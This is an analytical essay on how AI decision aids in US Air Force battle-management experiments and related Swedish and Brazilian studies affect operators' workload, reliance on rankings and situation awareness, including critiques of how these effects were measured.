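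### Three hundred options for each problem

Two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one problem's solutions.

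Nobody would review them all, so the software ranked them. Reviewing only the top three for each problem would take the operator ten minutes of the hour. This is manageable, but the operator would depend on the ranking and never see 99 per cent of what the software had considered.

According to the same official account, one tool's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Its errors were probably not independent, because correcting a single fault in the algorithm would have raised its validity to more than 90 per cent, which means that about two-thirds of the errors had the same cause. If the errors had been independent, all three top options would be wrong for fewer than 3 problems in 100, and an operator could often spot a bad option by comparing it with a good one. But when all three options overlook the weather, an operator could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

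Ohlund argues for producing many options so that a commander can switch to another if the situation changes. This is a good reason for the software to search widely, but not for it to display everything it finds. An air defence crew might do better with two options that differ in an important way, such as firing now or sending a fighter to look, shown with any assumption both depend on.

Linking the tools, as in MASH, adds another problem because each tool works from the previous one's output. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, only 73 per cent of the final plans would rest on three correct steps. A mistake in the first step could be the hardest to see, since the last tool might write an otherwise sensible plan to attack an airliner that the first had misidentified as a bomber.

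### Awareness was not among the published measures

The Air Force's human performance researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the official accounts of the series mention no test of situation awareness. DefenseScoop wrote that the tools gave operators "a more holistic picture of the battlespace". The operators it interviewed had mainly learned about options they would not have considered, such as using a satellite instead of a reconnaissance aircraft. That is useful, but it is different from understanding what an approaching aircraft is doing.

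Measuring awareness would have been fairly easy. The experiments already included simulator runs with and without AI, so researchers could have frozen some runs and asked SAGAT questions. They would also have needed to vary the order of the runs, because in DASH 1 the runs without AI came first and practice could account for part of the improvement. The HAIL and TADMUS trials avoided this problem by balancing the order.

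Practice may have helped in MASH as well. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Captain Adam Sochia says that his team, working with the tool, could deal with five or six orders in the 50 minutes to an hour that one order had taken them a week earlier.

If that is typical, the team spent about ten minutes on each order instead of 50 or more. AI can free operators to study the wider picture only if they keep some of the time they save, and Sochia's team used it to take on more work. A commander may want exactly that during a raid, but it is no reason to expect that the team knew more about any one target or about the air situation as a whole.

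Officers mostly describe the problem as too much information and too little time. Claude called it "an eye-opening experience" to sit at a battle manager's display and see how much was coming in. Carranza, a battle manager in DASH 2, said the job was difficult because so many orders arrived at once. These statements are good evidence that overload is a real concern. Neither officer discusses the opposite danger, that an operator will lose attention during hours in which little happens, and runs of 45 minutes or an hour were too short to show it.

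Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes an experiment in which a member of the Space Force led the crew. In the article, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory says that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". The article gives no workload scores to support this claim, and Frost has an interest in it because her laboratory helped run the experiment.

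The Air Force also wants to be able to replace one company's tool with a better one at any time. DefenseScoop reports that Luke Cropsey, then the major general in charge of its command and control programmes, called this "disposable software". Replacing tools this way would let crews benefit from rapid progress in AI, but each new tool would make its own kinds of errors. An operator who had learned that the old tool did not account for the weather would have to learn which factors the new one left out.

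### What radar operators wanted to see

The DASH developers consulted battle managers while writing their tools. Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) covered the display in more detail in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*. Their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was a joint project with Saab, which makes radars and the software for using them.

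In initial interviews, five Saab employees with military experience, two who worked with surface radar and three with airborne radar, all described their main task as finding anomalies. To do this, they first had to know what normal traffic looked like. This is a reason for caution about hiding aircraft that an AI classifies as harmless, because those aircraft show the operator what is normal.

Hallenberg and Palmgren then showed four of these experts several designs in which an imaginary AI emphasised important tracks. Blurring the rest of the map was unpopular because it removed too much detail. Making important tracks larger and the others fainter was less intrusive. A priority list also seemed promising to three of the four, who asked for several improvements:

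- arrows and numbers showing how far a track had moved up or down
- a bar showing how important each track was in absolute terms, since the top track on a quiet day may not be urgent
- a selected track that stays selected when the order changes

The first two requests would add a little explanation to each recommendation without adding a sentence to read.

The experts also tried a screen divided into several windows whose contents the AI could change. They could follow a change in one window, but two changes at once confused them, and with three they lost track of all of them. Hallenberg and Palmgren suggest making the changes one after another. In a surge, an aid that updated a threat ranking, a close-up and a recommendation together could leave the operator less aware than one that updated only one of them. Four people's reactions to a prototype cannot establish how many simultaneous changes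 operators can follow, but the problem is worth testing with more operators.

Hallenberg and Palmgren told the experts to assume that the AI was right, but the experts kept asking what its priorities were based on and wanted to be able to overrule it or turn it off. Some thought it might judge what they needed to see now, but not how they planned for what would happen next, and worried about losing control over this projection.

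In an earlier Chalmers thesis with Saab, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021) looked for uses of AI in airborne radar work. The most promising ideas were tools to translate speech, recognise formations, detect abnormal behaviour and show a timeline. This list suggests that operators have uses for AI that helps them follow events as well as for AI that proposes what to do.

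### A filter that fades some important tracks

Hallenberg and Palmgren tested the larger and fainter symbols on six people, five of them experienced operators. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five of the 150 tracks on a map, and participants had to click on them. With the filter on, three of the five were large and bright and the other two were faint, to imitate a filter that plays down some tracks the operator needs to see. In some one-minute rounds, participants also listened to a series of letters and reported repeats, which added to their workload.

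| Extra workload | Better with the filter | Better without | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Higher | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that the filter helps most under a high workload, but a result of four against one could easily be due to chance. The participants' sense of control changed more clearly. When they had no extra work, all of them felt at least as much in control without the filter, but under the higher workload most felt more in control with it. This suggests letting operators turn on such a filter themselves when they get busy.

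An operator's total score can also rise while they find fewer of the tracks the AI got wrong. Each round had 18 bright tracks and 12 faint ones. Suppose an operator finds 20 of the 30 without the filter, including 8 of the 12 that the filter would have faded. With the filter, the same operator might find all 18 bright tracks but only 4 faint ones. The score rises from 20 to 22, but the number of missed faint tracks doubles from 4 to 8. The thesis reports the same pattern, with participants finding nearly all the bright tracks but having more trouble with the faint ones than with tracks on the ordinary map.

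The thesis uses the number of tracks found to measure situation awareness. This measure covers only perception, because participants did not have to know what any aircraft was or where it was going.

### The cost of an explanation on a disconnected computer

Armed forces often cannot send secret data to an outside company's servers, so an AI aid may have to run on whatever computer is available locally. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), describes such an aid, which they built for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and other equipment in photographs. The aid finds relevant passages in a technical manual and uses a language model to answer questions about them.

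Four analysts took a ten-question test on the manual's contents, and the aid was given the same questions. Three analysts answered every question correctly and the fourth got eight right. The four took between 15 and 42 minutes. The aid also got eight right, in 7.1 minutes. Because the analysts did not use the aid, the study cannot show whether it would have helped them.

The aid was this fast only when it gave answers without reasons. When Dantas and colleagues asked it to justify each answer in two to four lines, the test took 20.3 minutes and the score was still eight. The average time per question rose from 43 to 122 seconds. An explanation can therefore use up time before the operator starts reading it. In the extra 79 seconds, an aircraft at 360 knots would fly almost eight nautical miles.

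The delay came partly from running the model on a laptop whose graphics card had too little memory for it. A smaller model that did fit answered in about 3 seconds without reasons and 44 with them. It also got fewer answers right when it gave reasons, five instead of seven. Dantas and colleagues think an early mistake in the reasoning may have led it to the wrong answer. However, a difference of two questions is too small to be sure, and they also changed a setting that affects how randomly the model chooses its words.

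Better computers and newer models would reduce these delays. An air defence aid could also prepare explanations for its highest-ranked tracks before anyone asks for them. But the evidence might change in the meantime, so the display should show how old an explanation is, or replace it when the aircraft turns.

Dantas and colleagues also asked the analysts to identify a target and write a report without AI. The analysts rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7. This is a reason to try an aid, but it is not evidence that this one would make the work easier. The researchers plan to have the same analysts repeat the task with the aid.

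### Reports from combat and the effect of secrecy

The claim in the title of *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that necessity had led his command to apply machine learning tools in combat. His confidence is evidence that the military values the tool, but confirming that it saved aircraft would require an estimate of how many would have been lost without it. Even if it did save aircraft, crews might have followed good warnings without understanding the situation better.

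Secrecy makes such claims hard to check. It can also slow experiments, because getting new software approved for a classified network can take months. The DASH organisers avoided this delay by using unclassified approximations of real data, which let six companies and foreign allies take part in DASH 3 but made the task less familiar to the crews. The Air Force does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot follow a tool from one experiment to the next. It plans to move successful tools to classified networks, where crews will use them on real data for longer periods but the results are least likely to become public.

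The reasons for keeping radar ranges and missile performance secret need not apply to awareness scores. In 2008, Barnett and Ross published the SAGAT percentages of soldiers using an Army map. An air force could likewise report how much crews' scores changed with an AI aid, and how many planted errors they caught, without naming the weapons or describing the scenario.
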